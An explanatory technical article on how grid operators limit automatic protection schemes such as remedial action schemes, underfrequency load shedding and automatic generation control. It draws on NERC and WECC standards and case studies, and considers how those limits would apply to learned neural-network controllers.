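# Limits on automatic grid schemes, and what such limits would mean for learned controllers

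## What automatic grid schemes do and how they can cause harm

An automatic grid scheme is a combination of instruments, logic and switches that changes the state of the power system without waiting for a human operator. Some schemes make small adjustments throughout the day, while others may go months without acting and then disconnect a power station, or several districts of a city, in a fraction of a second. Engineers accept this because they decide in advance what a scheme responds to and what it can do. Three widely used kinds are remedial action schemes, underfrequency load shedding and automatic generation control, which differ considerably in speed and in the damage a wrong action can cause.

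### Balance, frequency and contingencies

The wires of a grid store almost no energy. Generators therefore have to feed in, at every moment, as much power as customers and line losses take out. (A battery counts as a customer while it charges and as a generator while it discharges.)

Frequency is the visible sign of this balance. The *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's reliability standards, treats each interconnection as one large machine. An interconnection is a region whose generators all turn in step, and North America has four. Frequency is the machine's speed, normally 60 hertz, or cycles per second. When supply falls short, the missing energy comes from the generators' spinning rotors, which slow down, and frequency drops. A surplus speeds them up. Anyone with a meter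 can measure frequency at a wall socket, and a relay in a substation can detect a shortfall from frequency alone, without information about which power station failed.

When a large generator stops, grid frequency falls. The energy stored in the remaining rotors slows the fall, and so do motors on the grid, which turn more slowly and draw less power as frequency drops. Governors, which NERC compares to the cruise control of a car, raise the output of the other generators within seconds. In one event on the western grid, frequency reached its lowest point about ten seconds after the loss. Governors only stop the fall, and slower controls then take several minutes to bring frequency back to 60 hertz. According to the US energy regulator, FERC (2020), an interconnection's response depends largely on which types of generation are running and at what levels, so the same loss can cause a barely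 noticeable dip on one day and a serious one on another.

Engineers call the sudden loss of a line, generator or other grid element a contingency. A contingency can overload other lines even when supply still matches demand. Suppose a power station supplies a city over two lines, neither of which can carry the station's full output alone. If one line fails while the station is at full output, its share of the power shifts at once to the other line and overloads it. At low output the same failure does no harm, so the effect of a contingency depends on the state of the grid just before it.

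The time available to respond depends on the problem. An overloaded line heats up gradually, and the *Remedial Action Scheme Design Guide* (2022) from WECC, the council that oversees reliability on the western grid, allows up to several minutes for such cases. A slow voltage collapse may leave several seconds. The fastest problems usually leave less than one second, sometimes only a few cycles of 17 milliseconds each. For instance, a short circuit near a power station can stop the generators from delivering their power while the turbines keep driving them. The rotors then run ahead of the rest of the grid, and beyond a certain angle nothing pulls them back into step. Operators can't read an alarm in that time, and control-centre computers are also too slow, since WECC puts their round trip from measurement to action at four seconds or more. People therefore have to decide how to handle such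 events when they design the scheme.

### The three schemes

A remedial action scheme (RAS), also called a special protection system, detects conditions that planners have studied in advance and takes a corrective step they have already chosen. It typically monitors circuit breaker positions, line flows, and voltages, and it responds by tripping generators or reducing their power, disconnecting customers, or switching lines. Ordinary protection also opens breakers, but only to isolate faulty equipment, whereas a RAS deals with the consequences elsewhere on the grid. It acts within a few cycles to minutes, depending on the problem. Utilities often choose a RAS over a new line because the line would cost more and take longer to build. The owner, usually a transmission or generating company, is responsible for the scheme. *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023), NERC standard PRC-012-2, also requires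 the owner to obtain approval from the reliability coordinator, the body with the widest view of the region's grid, before putting a scheme into service.

Underfrequency load shedding (UFLS) uses relays at many substations to disconnect blocks of customers when frequency falls below set values. Each relay needs only the frequency at its own location and acts within seconds or fractions of a second. The disconnected customers lose power so that the rest of the interconnection can keep it. NERC describes UFLS as a safety net for severe disturbances. In North America, planning coordinators, who study how an area's grid will perform, design the programme, and the utilities that own the relays carry it out.

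Automatic generation control (AGC) is a program that runs continuously in the control centre. It reads the frequency and the flows on the lines to neighbouring areas, and calculates the area control error (ACE), which is the imbalance in megawatts. It then sends generators new output targets that bring the error towards zero. *AGC Frequency Control* (Berry, 1999), a draft description of the data exchanges involved, gives a cycle of two to five seconds. The effect builds up over minutes, partly because large generators cannot change output quickly. The balancing authority, the organisation that matches generation to demand inside a metered area, is responsible for AGC. Texas and Quebec have one balancing authority each, while the eastern and western grids have many.

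### Failing to act and acting wrongly

A scheme can cause harm by failing to act. *Remedial Action Schemes* gives the example of a power station that becomes unstable after a short circuit unless a RAS trips one of its generating units, which lets the others stay in step. If one relay in the scheme fails at that moment, the whole station becomes unstable.

The same scheme can also trip a healthy unit when there is no disturbance on the grid, causing a contingency itself. If a RAS drops too much generation, frequency can fall far enough to trigger load shedding, which WECC tells designers to avoid. AGC can fail in a similar way, but more slowly. If it loses the measurement from a line or a power station, it may raise or lower the output of other generators when no change is needed.

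Protection engineers use "dependability" for the certainty that a scheme acts when it should, and "security" for the certainty that it does not act when it should not, which is a separate matter from cybersecurity. The *Draft Remedial Action Scheme Guidelines* (2022) from AEMO, the Australian market operator, call the corresponding failures "failure to operate" and "spurious operation". Both include partial cases, so a scheme that trips only two of three intended generators has failed to operate. AEMO asks designers to rate the consequences of both failures, and of one scheme interfering with another, on a five-step scale. In the worst category, more than half of customer demand in a state or territory may lose supply.

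Improving one quality often reduces the other. A relay has to distinguish real faults from harmless disturbances that resemble them. A more sensitive relay will catch fainter faults, but it will also respond to more disturbances that would have passed by themselves. Pond, Lu and Mack (2009), in *Dependability Versus Security*, call this an "age-old battle" over how sensitive to make a relay so that it detects every fault without disconnecting more than it should.

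Duplicating equipment involves the same trade-off between missed events and false trips. Suppose a detector misses 1% of real events and has a 1% chance of a false alarm in a given period. If there are two detectors and either can trip the generator, the chance of a miss falls to 0.01%, but the chance of a false trip rises to about 2%. If both must agree, the chance of a miss is about 2% and the chance of a false trip is 0.01%. With three detectors, any two of which must agree, both chances are about 0.03%, so spending more on equipment can reduce both kinds of error. Some large schemes in the West use two-out-of-three voting for this reason, and WECC describes designs with two complete voting sets side by side. These figures assume that the detectors fail independently, but three detectors with the same wrong setting will all give the same wrong result.

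Over-tripping, or disconnecting more than necessary, is a cheaper way to make a scheme dependable. Suppose a scheme must disconnect 100 megawatts of customers and is connected to five sites of 25 megawatts each. If one site fails to respond, the scheme still disconnects enough. If all five respond, 25 megawatts of customers lose supply unnecessarily, and a false operation disconnects 125 megawatts instead of 100. *Remedial Action Schemes* explains that demand at the chosen sites may also grow over the years, until a false operation that the grid could once tolerate overloads equipment. Partly for this reason, NERC requires a fresh evaluation of each scheme at least every five years.

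### Five limits on a scheme's authority

No design removes both kinds of failure altogether, so engineers also restrict what a failing scheme is able to do.

A scheme's trigger is the measured event or condition that makes it act. For example, a scheme that protects a line from overload might disconnect customers when the current on that line reaches 1,000 amperes. At 990 amperes it would do nothing, regardless of conditions elsewhere on the grid.

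The action set is the complete list of actions a scheme can take. For the power station with two lines, the list could have one entry, which is to reduce the station's output to what one line can carry. The scheme has no connection to any other breaker. The list matters to a reviewer because the worst false operation is often the one in which every programmed action happens at once. If the list is short and complete, a planner can simulate that case and see whether the grid survives.

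Limits can cap how much a scheme changes and how quickly. AEMO proposes that a RAS should not raise the net loss of generation after a single credible contingency above 100 megawatts, unless AEMO and the network company agree on another reasonable limit. A contingency is credible if operators consider it reasonably possible. A ramp limit restricts speed. If a generator may change its output by only 5 megawatts a minute, a mistaken order to add 100 megawatts takes twenty minutes to carry out, which gives an operator time to notice. A scheme that must finish acting in half a second can't have this protection, so it has to rely more on the cap on size.

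Arming makes a scheme ready to act on its trigger. In an example from *Remedial Action Schemes*, the scheme needs to be armed when the combined flow on two lines exceeds 500 megawatts. Below that level it is unarmed, and a sensor that wrongly reports a lost line has no effect. A dispatcher or an automatic calculation can arm the scheme. Some fast schemes are in effect always armed, so they lack this protection.

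A scheme's defined failure state is the condition it goes to when it loses data, communication or a component. Designers choose different failure states. WECC wants the loss of a communication channel never to cause a false operation, so if the channel fails, the breakers stay as they are. AEMO mentions the opposite arrangement, in which the equipment exchanges a regular "heartbeat" signal and the generator reduces its output if the signal stops. This makes sense where reducing output does little harm and an unprotected overload could do a lot. It would be a poor choice for a scheme that disconnects a city, since a broken radio link would then cause a blackout. In both cases an engineer chose the failure state in advance, and a reviewer can dispute that choice.

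### Learned controllers

In the schemes described so far, a person wrote the rule. A learned controller instead acquires its rule, a mapping from measurements to actions, by fitting to data or simulation. In reinforcement learning, a common method, a program tries actions on a simulated grid and receives a score for each outcome. The score might be higher when frequency stays near 60 hertz and few customers lose supply. The program then adjusts its internal numbers so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Engineers choose the simulator, the inputs and the score, but nobody writes down what the controller should do when a particular line fails. The mapping is often a neural network, a long chain of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions with thousands or millions of weights.

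By contrast, WECC expects the reviewer of a RAS to receive documentation of the scheme's logic as a written description, equations, flow charts, logic tables or a mixture of these, with every input and output included. For example, a scheme that watches three lines, each in or out of service, and is either armed or unarmed has four yes-or-no inputs, which make sixteen combinations. A reviewer can read all sixteen rows of its logic table and check whether the action in each is right, knowing that they cover every combination.

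A neural network with fifty continuous measurements as inputs has no such table. Even with each measurement divided into just ten levels, the table would need 10^50 rows. The network also contains no rule such as "if line 2 is out, trip unit 4", because its response to the loss of line 2 may depend on the other forty-nine measurements. Anyone can inspect the weights and compute the output for a given input. But a single weight seldom corresponds to a condition that a reviewer could approve or strike out, and correct answers at a thousand test points do not establish how the network responds between them.

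Hand-written schemes and learned controllers differ by degree in how easily they can be reviewed. A decision tree with a dozen branches is as easy to read as a flow chart, even if a computer fitted it to data. Hand-written schemes can also be hard to test, and WECC acknowledges that testing every feature of large and complex ones over the full range of operating conditions can be impractical. When complete testing is impractical, a reviewer can still read the logic of a hand-written scheme, but mostly can't do so for a neural network.

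Some of the five limits can be enforced without access to a learned controller's logic. A controller with no connection to a breaker cannot open it, whatever the controller's weights are, and a separate device on the output can enforce a ramp limit regardless of how the controller computed its request. Triggers are harder to apply to learned controllers. A controller that adjusts its output every few seconds, as AGC does, has no single moment when it starts to act, so its designers would have to decide which conditions allow it to run at all.

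## Remedial action schemes: triggers, action tables, arming and failure tests

Two documents describe how engineers in North America limit a remedial action scheme. The NERC standard PRC-012-2, *Remedial Action Schemes*, is binding and took effect in the United States on 1 January 2021. It sets tests that a scheme has to pass and mostly leaves the design to the owner. WECC's July 2022 design guide, written by relay engineers, covers the design and recommends best practices without setting requirements.

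Both the standard and the guide appear to be current. In a Federal Register notice (2025), FERC treated PRC-012-2 as the standard in force. It also explained that new definitions extend the standard to owners of smaller solar, wind and battery plants, of 20 megavolt-amperes (roughly 20 megawatts) or more, if they own part of a scheme. The August draft of NERC's *Reliability Standards Development Plan 2027-2029* (2026) lists no revision of PRC-012-2 among the projects NERC finished in 2026 or expects to finish before it changes its drafting process in 2027. Levitt, Thomas and colleagues still cited the 2022 edition of the guide in *Making Full Use of Transmission Capacity* (2026), a June presentation to FERC's staff.

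### What sets a scheme off

WECC sorts schemes by what they detect. An event-based scheme detects the outage itself, for instance through electrical contacts that show that a circuit breaker has opened, and then carries out the action planned for that outage. This is called open-loop control because the scheme acts without waiting to see how the grid responds. Designers commonly use it where only very fast action can prevent instability. They can save another one to five cycles (17 to 80 milliseconds), depending on the equipment, by sensing the current in the coil that opens the breaker instead of waiting for the breaker to move.

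A parameter-based scheme infers the outage from a sudden change in a measured quantity, such as the power on a line. This helps when the breaker that opened is at the far end of the line and sends no signal. Control is still open-loop, because the planned action follows as soon as the change passes a set value. Most schemes of these two kinds use both events and measurements.

A response-based scheme works in a closed loop, measuring how the grid behaves during a disturbance, acting, and measuring again. To relieve an overloaded line, it could disconnect 50 megawatts of customers, check the current, and disconnect another 50 if the line is still overloaded. The amount disconnected then fits the disturbance more closely than a single planned block would. But repeated measuring takes time, and WECC considers these schemes usually too slow to prevent instability after a severe disturbance.

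An event-based scheme is easier to review, because a planner can list the events and simulate the action that follows each one. A response-based scheme may stop after one step or go through all of them, depending on how the grid responds, so the planner also has to check the total action taken after each step. A learned controller that keeps reading measurements and adjusting its output would be more like a response-based scheme.

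Triggers can also go off without an event. If a technician leaves a maintenance switch in the wrong position, the scheme can receive a report that a line is out while the line is still carrying power. WECC suggests that the scheme accept the report only if the current on the line has also dropped below a set level. That level must be higher than the small current the line draws with its far end open, and lower than the smallest current it carries in normal use. Current alone is a poor guide to whether a line is out if the flow on that line sometimes reverses, because the flow then passes through zero while the line is still in service.

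### How much to trip

Planners use simulations to find the smallest and, where it matters, the largest action that keeps the grid within its performance limits after each contingency. For example, if losing a line overloads its neighbours, a planner can simulate the loss with 50 megawatts of customer load disconnected, then 100, then 150, until the overload disappears. That amount is the minimum. The maximum is the most load that can be disconnected before another limit is violated. WECC gives the example of high voltage, which can result from disconnecting too much load.

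The scheme then needs a margin above the minimum, because part of it may fail. Let *m* be the minimum, *M* the maximum, and *A* the amount the scheme is ready to trip. If the largest single block, *b*, might stay connected, the scheme needs *A* − *b* ≥ *m* to be sure to trip enough and *A* ≤ *M* to avoid doing harm. Both conditions can hold only if *M* − *m* ≥ *b*.

For instance, suppose the minimum is 300 megawatts, the maximum is 380, and customers are grouped in blocks of 100 megawatts. No value of *A* works, because three blocks leave only 200 megawatts if one fails, and four exceed the maximum. With blocks of 50, the scheme could arm 350 megawatts and meet both conditions. WECC points out that any action beyond the necessary margin makes the scheme more expensive and affects more customers.

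Some caps are set for a whole grid or region rather than in the study of an individual scheme. A scheme on the western grid should never trip more generation than a reference loss that the whole interconnection plans for, unless it also disconnects enough customers to match the excess. Levitt and colleagues compare the limits that regional operators set. In California, a scheme may disconnect at most 250 megawatts of customers after a single contingency. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in part of the central United States, allows a long-term scheme to disconnect up to 200 megawatts of customers and 600 megawatts of generation. PJM, the operator for much of the mid-Atlantic region, does not allow the schemes in its plans to disconnect any customers.

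These studies produce an action table, which lists the action to take and the time available for each combination of grid state and contingency.

### Arming and the dispatcher

Planners also decide when a scheme must be armed. The most common measure is the power on certain lines, but generation levels, voltages and breaker positions can also matter. Each contingency may have its own threshold.

In automatic arming, a computer in the control centre or at a substation compares the measurements with the thresholds and arms the scheme. WECC wants the dispatcher, the operator on duty in the control centre, to see at least whether the scheme is armed. In manual arming, the dispatcher arms the scheme, following a written procedure or a computer's recommendation. Where a computer works out the recommendation, the guide suggests keeping a lookup table as a backup. If the computer fails, the dispatcher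 can find the row that matches the line flow and the lines in service, and arm the amount listed there.

Dispatchers also have some choice over the action. If disconnecting customers at either station A or station B would be enough, the scheme picks one and the dispatcher can substitute the other. Many owners of several schemes have built screens where a dispatcher can check that each location is available, read alarms, change the locations, and arm or disarm the scheme. Dispatchers have to do all of this before the contingency, because a fast scheme finishes before anyone could step in.

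An automatically armed scheme can be in service but unarmed when it is monitoring the grid and conditions do not yet require action. A dispatcher who sees only the word "unarmed" cannot tell whether the scheme is in this state or somebody has switched it off. *Remedial Action Schemes* therefore recommends separate indications of whether the scheme is in service and whether it is able to operate. In the West, the reliability coordinator also receives the arming status.

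### Three lines and one large customer

Levitt and colleagues use a simple grid to show why arming is useful. Three lines, each able to carry 500 megawatts, feed a 1,000-megawatt load. With all three in service, each carries 333 megawatts. If one fails, the other two carry 500 megawatts each, which is their limit. Nobody needs to lose power, so the scheme stays unarmed.

Now the owner takes one line out for maintenance. The remaining two carry 500 megawatts each, and if one fails, the other has to carry the full 1,000, twice its limit. The scheme is therefore armed to disconnect 500 megawatts as soon as either line fails. Without a scheme, the operator would have to cut 500 megawatts before the maintenance began. Each line would then carry 250, and either could carry the full 500 if the other failed.

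The original example has a constant load. If the load varies, the same reasoning gives a small action table:

| Lines in service | Load (MW) | Effect of losing one more line | Scheme |
|---|---:|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | Two lines carry 500 MW each | Unarmed |
| 2 | 500 or less | One line carries the whole load | Unarmed |
| 2 | 800 | One line is 300 MW over its limit | Armed to trip 300 MW |
| 2 | 1,000 | One line is 500 MW over its limit | Armed to trip 500 MW |

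Suppose the maintenance takes four weeks, or 672 hours. Cutting 500 megawatts in advance deprives customers of 336,000 megawatt-hours, even if no second line fails. With the scheme, customers lose power only if a second line fails. If the repair then takes six hours, they lose 3,000 megawatt-hours. A third option is to build a fourth line, which would stand idle or lightly loaded for most of the year.

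This comparison assumes the scheme works. If it fails to act, the last line carries double its limit until its own protection disconnects it, and then all 1,000 megawatts of load lose supply. An operator who had cut 500 megawatts beforehand would have kept the other 500 supplied. Levitt and colleagues, who recommend wider use of such schemes, call the second outage very unlikely but don't estimate its probability.

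Some operators have spent heavily to avoid this dependence. From 1987, PJM relied on a scheme to keep the Artificial Island nuclear site in New Jersey stable. In 2015, it recommended $275 million of transmission upgrades, including a line under the Delaware River, so that it would no longer need the scheme.

### A scheme that was always armed

The owners of Palo Verde, a nuclear power station west of Phoenix, had to replace a scheme that was armed when it did not need to be. *Wide Area Special Protection Scheme on the Salt River Project System* (Adamiak, Sykes and Brunello, 2006) describes both versions. Studies had shown that the western grid could lose two of the station's three 1,287-megawatt reactors at once and remain stable. The owners then decided to raise the reactors' output, starting with an extra 120 megawatts from one. New studies found that losing two reactors at the higher output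 would overload the lines between California and Oregon and take frequency slightly below 59.75 hertz. Disconnecting 120 megawatts of customer demand would prevent both problems.

The owners wanted to sell the extra power soon, so they began with a quick solution. Relays would disconnect each owner's share of customers, plus a margin, when frequency fell to 59.75 hertz. The relays measured nothing at Palo Verde and were always armed, even when the reactors were running at lower output. Any other disturbance in the West that took frequency that low could also have disconnected these customers. The owners accepted this risk but wanted to eliminate it as soon as possible.

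The replacement arms only when the combined output of any two reactors exceeds 2,550 megawatts, slightly less than two reactors produced before the upgrade. Once armed, it acts only if two reactors trip within five minutes of each other. A drop in frequency caused by a failure elsewhere meets neither condition.

The new scheme also keeps the armed load between a lower and an upper limit. It uses fourteen substations around Phoenix, none of which serve hospitals or other critical customers. They arm one after another until the total reaches 150 megawatts, which is 30 more than the grid needs. As demand rises during the day, the armed substations carry more load. When the total passes 250 megawatts, some disarm in reverse order. A false operation by one correctly working system would therefore disconnect roughly 150 to 250 megawatts, and only when the reactors were running at high output.

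The old relays needed only one local measurement and no communication. The new scheme depends on measurements from the power station, a fibre-optic network and coordination among 15 sites. Better arming made the scheme much less likely to act wrongly, but it also added parts that could fail when the scheme was needed.

### Two failure tests

*Remedial Action Schemes* requires planners to examine both kinds of failure, starting from the failure of a single component. Owners document the results before a scheme goes into service, and the planning coordinator repeats the tests in the evaluation done every five years.

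To test for inadvertent operation, the planner assumes that one component malfunctions and makes the scheme act when it should not. The grid has to remain stable, with no cascade of further outages. Equipment has to stay within its ratings, and voltages have to stay within their limits during and after the event. In the three-line example, a faulty relay might disconnect 500 megawatts of customers while all the lines in service are healthy. The planner would have to show that the grid still meets these requirements despite the sudden surplus of power.

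To test for failure to act, the planner assumes that the contingency occurs and one component of the scheme fails. The grid must still meet NERC's planning standard for that contingency. For the three lines, this could mean showing that the scheme still disconnects 500 megawatts when one radio link has failed. Schemes for extreme events, such as several simultaneous failures, do not need redundant components because NERC sets no performance requirements for those events.

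A scheme passes the inadvertent-operation test if the grid can tolerate all of its programmed actions happening at once. Otherwise, the designer can pass the test by arranging the components so that no single malfunction triggers the scheme, for example through voting.

An earlier version of the standard required the grid to withstand inadvertent operation, without the words about a single component. *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes*, which Henneberg and Erwin wrote when they were the chair and a member of the drafting team, explains that adding those words allows utilities to use schemes against extreme events and encourages designers to build in protection against false operation.

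A scheme can also pass even though the grid would not survive its full action at the wrong moment. Voting does not protect against a mistake that all the controllers share, and three processors running copies of the same neural network would agree on any wrong decision. A simulation in which the grid stays within its limits when the controller takes its worst permitted action would be stronger evidence that the grid can withstand such an error.

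Besides the tests on paper, owners must test the equipment at least every six years to check that the scheme detects conditions correctly and takes the right action in time. They may test it in segments, and a correct operation during a real event counts as a test of the parts involved. After any operation or failure to operate, they have 120 days to analyse what happened, unless they agree on another schedule with the reliability coordinator.

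### Redundancy, voting and over-tripping

Engineers often call these redundancy requirements. Henneberg and Erwin prefer the term "immunity to single component failure" because duplicating equipment is only one way to achieve it.

Full duplication covers the sensors, communication channels, logic processors, power supplies and trip circuits, but utilities make some exceptions. According to WECC, two otherwise separate systems may share a microwave tower, and they may share a station battery if each has its own fused circuit and an alarm reports battery failures. Some owners continue normal operation when one of two systems is out of service, while others lower the permitted flow on the lines or bring in a third system.

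Some large schemes run two sets of three controllers side by side, with two-out-of-three voting in each set. In the earlier example, where each detector had a 1% chance of each kind of error, one voting set had about a 0.03% chance of missing an event and the same chance of a false trip. If either of two such sets can trip the generators, the chance that both miss an event falls to about one in eleven million, while the chance of a false trip doubles to about 0.06%. These figures again assume that failures are independent.

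Redundant systems may also produce different results without any component failing. The two systems at Palo Verde each added up the armed load from slightly imprecise measurements, so they sometimes armed different substations. A real trip would then have disconnected more customers than necessary. Each system kept 150 to 250 megawatts armed, so two completely different selections would have disconnected 300 to 500 megawatts when only 120 were needed. When the selections diverged, operators switched the systems off and on again, one at a time, to make them match. For redundant logic processors, WECC recommends at least an alarm for a mismatch, with standing orders for the operator's response.

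Deliberate over-tripping can replace some of this duplication, for instance where a scheme has only one communication channel to each group of customers. Over-tripping can also cover circuit breakers that fail to open, which WECC regards as a credible failure even for breakers with two trip coils. The scheme can arm extra generation for tripping, equal to the largest unit that might stay connected. Ordinary breaker-failure protection, which opens the surrounding breakers, may be too slow for a scheme that must act in a fraction of a second, and it can also disconnect healthy equipment at a bad time.

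A correct operation will usually trip all of the surplus, so the designer has to check it against the upper limit on the action. If demand in the armed blocks later falls, the scheme may no longer disconnect enough when one block stays connected.

Operators can provide the backup when there is enough time. *Remedial Action Schemes* accepts manual steps, such as changing the output of generators, if operators can complete them before the overloaded equipment exceeds its time limit. If an alarm shows that part of a scheme has failed, the dispatcher may also act before any contingency, by reducing the flow on the lines until the scheme no longer needs to be armed. Each reduction costs money, and utilities that would need frequent reductions tend to find full duplication cheaper.

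### Schemes with limited impact

The reliability coordinator can exempt a scheme from both failure tests by designating it as "limited impact". To qualify, the scheme must be unable to cause or contribute to cascading outages, uncontrolled separation of the grid, instability, voltage collapse or poorly damped oscillations, either by operating falsely or by failing to operate. According to Henneberg and Erwin, the drafters needed the word "contribute" because a scheme might be one of several factors in a disturbance that would not have happened without it.

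A scheme that trips a generator to relieve an overloaded line might qualify. The owner would have to show that the grid can lose the generator when the line is healthy, and that if the scheme fails to trip it, the overload does no harm outside a limited area that studies have defined in advance. The line itself may exceed its rating. NERC reasons that extra equipment would complicate such a scheme with little benefit to the wider grid. Functional tests are also required at least once every twelve years instead of every six. WECC still advises owners to consider redundancy.

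When PRC-012-2 took effect, NERC recognised some older schemes as limited impact without a new study. WECC had classed these schemes as local because their failure to operate would not breach WECC's planning criteria and would disconnect less than 300 megawatts of customer load and less than 1,000 megawatts of generation. But the old definition, as *Remedial Action Schemes* reproduces it, did not mention false operation. Planning coordinators had five full calendar years from the start of 2021 to check whether the limited-impact designation still applied.

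The exemption depends on how much damage a scheme can do, not on how it reaches its decisions, so it might suit a learned controller better than most other parts of the standard do. A planner could establish the worst outcome from the action set and the cap on size, without interpreting the neural network. Because failure to act also counts, the planner would also have to show that the grid can do without the controller, which would rule out any controller that the grid needs for stability.

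### Jim Bridger

The Jim Bridger power station in Wyoming has four coal-fired units, and its lines run west towards customers in several states. It has needed a remedial action scheme since its construction in the early 1970s, because losing a line at high flow would make the grid unstable. The scheme prevents this by tripping generators within a few cycles. Shah, Hines and colleagues, in *Upgrading PacifiCorp's Jim Bridger RAS to Include Wind Generation*, describe how engineers adapted the version in service since 2009 to new wind farms that send power along the same route. The limit on the flow west remained at 2,400 megawatts.

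The scheme prepares its actions before anything fails. Every 200 milliseconds it calculates up to 64 arming levels for the contingencies it monitors. Each level is a flow in megawatts above which that contingency requires tripping. The amount to trip is

*G* = *K* × (*F* − *A*) − *X*,

where *F* is the flow west, *A* is the arming level, *K* is a coefficient that usually equals one, and *X* is the generation that the scheme has already tripped in the last five seconds. For example, if the flow is 2,300 megawatts, the arming level is 1,800, and the scheme has tripped nothing recently, it prepares to trip 500 megawatts. If the flow is 1,700, it trips nothing. Subtracting *X* stops the scheme from responding twice to the same shortage of line capacity.

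A formula sets the arming level by weighting the station's output, the flow on several lines, and the equipment that helps the lines carry power. Engineers derive the weights from system studies and store them in tables for different seasons and outages. A learned controller's weights also come from simulation, but this formula uses only eight weights at a time, and each applies to a quantity an engineer can name. A reviewer who doubts a weight can repeat the study behind it.

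After calculating how much generation to trip, the scheme selects generators. Operators may choose the coal units in advance; otherwise the program does. The scheme counts a megawatt of wind as less than a megawatt of coal because the wind farms are farther away. In one simulation, tripping 627 megawatts of wind had about the same effect as tripping 497 megawatts at Jim Bridger, and the study used a ratio of 1.3 megawatts of wind to one of coal. For the most serious faults, the coal units have to trip within five cycles, or 83 milliseconds, and the wind farms within eight.

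Other rules restrict the selection whatever the calculated need. The scheme may trip at most two of the four coal units in one scan, along with a limited amount of wind. If tripping any two units would split the station's main connection point into separate parts, the scheme trips only the largest unit and some wind, even if the formula gives a higher figure. The cap on wind is less clear, because Shah and colleagues give it as 627 megawatts, but the last step of their selection procedure selects a combination above that figure when nothing smaller is enough. A reviewer could find this discrepancy by reading the logic and ask the owner which rule applies.

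The engineers tested the new logic on a simulator with 130 cases for which planners had already worked out the correct actions. The tests revealed several situations in which the logic needed changing. The installed scheme has two systems with three controllers each, so the engineers could upgrade one system while the other remained in service. Before giving the upgraded system control, they ran it briefly in monitoring mode, where they could check its calculations and decisions but it could not trip anything.

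If the whole scheme fails for any reason, the station has to reduce its output to 1,300 megawatts, which is the scheme's defined failure state. A station producing 2,000 megawatts would lose 700 megawatts of output for as long as the scheme was out of service, so the owners have a strong reason to pay for six controllers. Operators know the lower limit in advance, and it does not depend on any working part of the scheme. For a learned controller to have the same kind of failure state, planners would first have to establish how much power the grid could carry safely without it. Someone would also have to be able to reduce the flow to that level, and until they did, the grid would be exposed to the contingency the controller was meant to handle.

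## Load shedding relays: fixed thresholds and fixed blocks

Underfrequency load shedding (UFLS) handles generation shortages that nobody planned for, unlike a remedial action scheme, which handles contingencies that planners have studied. Each UFLS relay has a few settings and one action, so a reviewer can easily work out everything it can do.

### How one relay works

The relay sits in a substation and measures the local voltage, which rises and falls in a regular wave. At 60 hertz each cycle lasts 16.67 milliseconds, and at 59.5 hertz it lasts 16.81. The relay times the cycles to calculate the frequency, then compares it with a threshold, for example 59.5 hertz. When the frequency drops below the threshold, a timer starts, and it resets if the frequency recovers. If the frequency is still too low when the timer runs out, perhaps a tenth of a second later, the relay opens the circuit breaker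 on a feeder, the line that carries power from the substation to a neighbourhood, and everyone on that line loses supply.

The delay is there because the two cycle lengths differ by only 0.14 milliseconds, and a nearby fault can distort the wave by more than that for a cycle or two. ERCOT's *Section 2* (2022), part of the Texas grid operator's rules, forbids certain large customers that have their own frequency protection from tripping on an instantaneous frequency measurement.

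Planners divide the load they are willing to shed into blocks, each with its own threshold, and utilities assign feeders to the blocks. One block may include hundreds of feeders across a region. Utilities often leave out feeders that serve hospitals and other critical customers.

### No communication and no arming

The relays in a block don't need to communicate. Frequency is nearly the same throughout an interconnection, so it reaches the threshold of every relay in the block at almost the same moment. Because the blocks have staggered thresholds, nobody has to calculate the size of the shortage or decide centrally how much load to shed. The second block's relays disconnect load only if frequency keeps falling to their threshold after the first block has been shed.

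UFLS relays are normally always armed. A shortage can come at any hour and from any combination of failures, so planners have no line flow or generator output that would indicate when the relays are needed. Texas requires at least 25% of the system's load to have automatic load shedding "at all times", according to ERCOT's *ROS Report* (2021). Because the relays are always armed, the threshold has to prevent unnecessary trips. Planners therefore set every threshold below the frequency they expect after the largest contingency in the interconnection's plans, according to NERC's *Recommended Approaches for UFLS Program Design with Increasing Penetrations of DERs* (2021). Permanent arming was a drawback at Palo Verde, where the relays were meant for one event, but a safety net should respond to any large enough shortage.

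A relay usually opens its breaker by sending current from the substation battery through a trip coil. If the relay loses power, it can't send that current, and the feeder stays connected. The feeder also stays connected if the relay loses its voltage measurement, because the relay measures frequency by timing the voltage wave.

An underfrequency relay can mistake the loss of a local line for a shortage on the whole grid. When the transmission line into a substation trips, motors on the feeders keep spinning for a moment and produce a voltage whose frequency falls as they slow down. The relay could respond by disconnecting the feeders and locking them out just before the line recloses and restores supply. PRC-006-NPCC-2, the north-eastern edition of NERC's *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding*, therefore has planners set inhibit thresholds, such as a voltage below which the relay may not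 trip. Coasting motors typically sustain about 70% of normal voltage, but more where underground cables supply them. If the voltage threshold is too high, it would also block the relay in a real emergency in which voltage was low.

In all these cases, the defined failure state leaves customers connected. This is acceptable because each relay controls so little load. If a block of 100 equal feeders should shed 6% of the load and five relays fail, the block sheds 5.7%, and the next block can make up the difference.

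### How fast frequency falls

The time available for shedding depends on the size of the shortage and on the energy stored in the spinning generators. Just after the loss, frequency falls at the rate

df/dt = (Δ*P* / *S*) × *f*₀ / (2*H*).

Δ*P* is the deficit, the megawatts by which demand exceeds generation. *S* is the system rating, the combined capacity of the generators still running. *f*₀ is the normal frequency. *H* is the inertia constant, the energy stored in the rotors at normal speed divided by *S*. It is the number of seconds the rotors could supply the system's full rated power from stored energy alone.

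The formula follows from conservation of energy. The rotors hold *HS* of energy at normal speed, and because kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, they hold *HS*(*f*/*f*₀)² at frequency *f*. A 1% drop in speed therefore releases about 2% of the energy, which explains the 2 in the formula. Setting the rate at which the rotors lose energy equal to the deficit gives the formula, as long as *f* is close to *f*₀.

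In this example, a 60-hertz grid with *H* = 4 seconds suddenly lacks 10% of its power. The example assumes that load equals the system rating, so all percentages have the same base, and ignores the governors and the slight drop in demand as motors slow down. Frequency then falls at 0.10 × 60 / 8 = 0.75 hertz per second. Relays are set to shed one 6% block of load at 59.5 hertz and another at 59.3 hertz. Each block disconnects 0.1 seconds after frequency passes its threshold.

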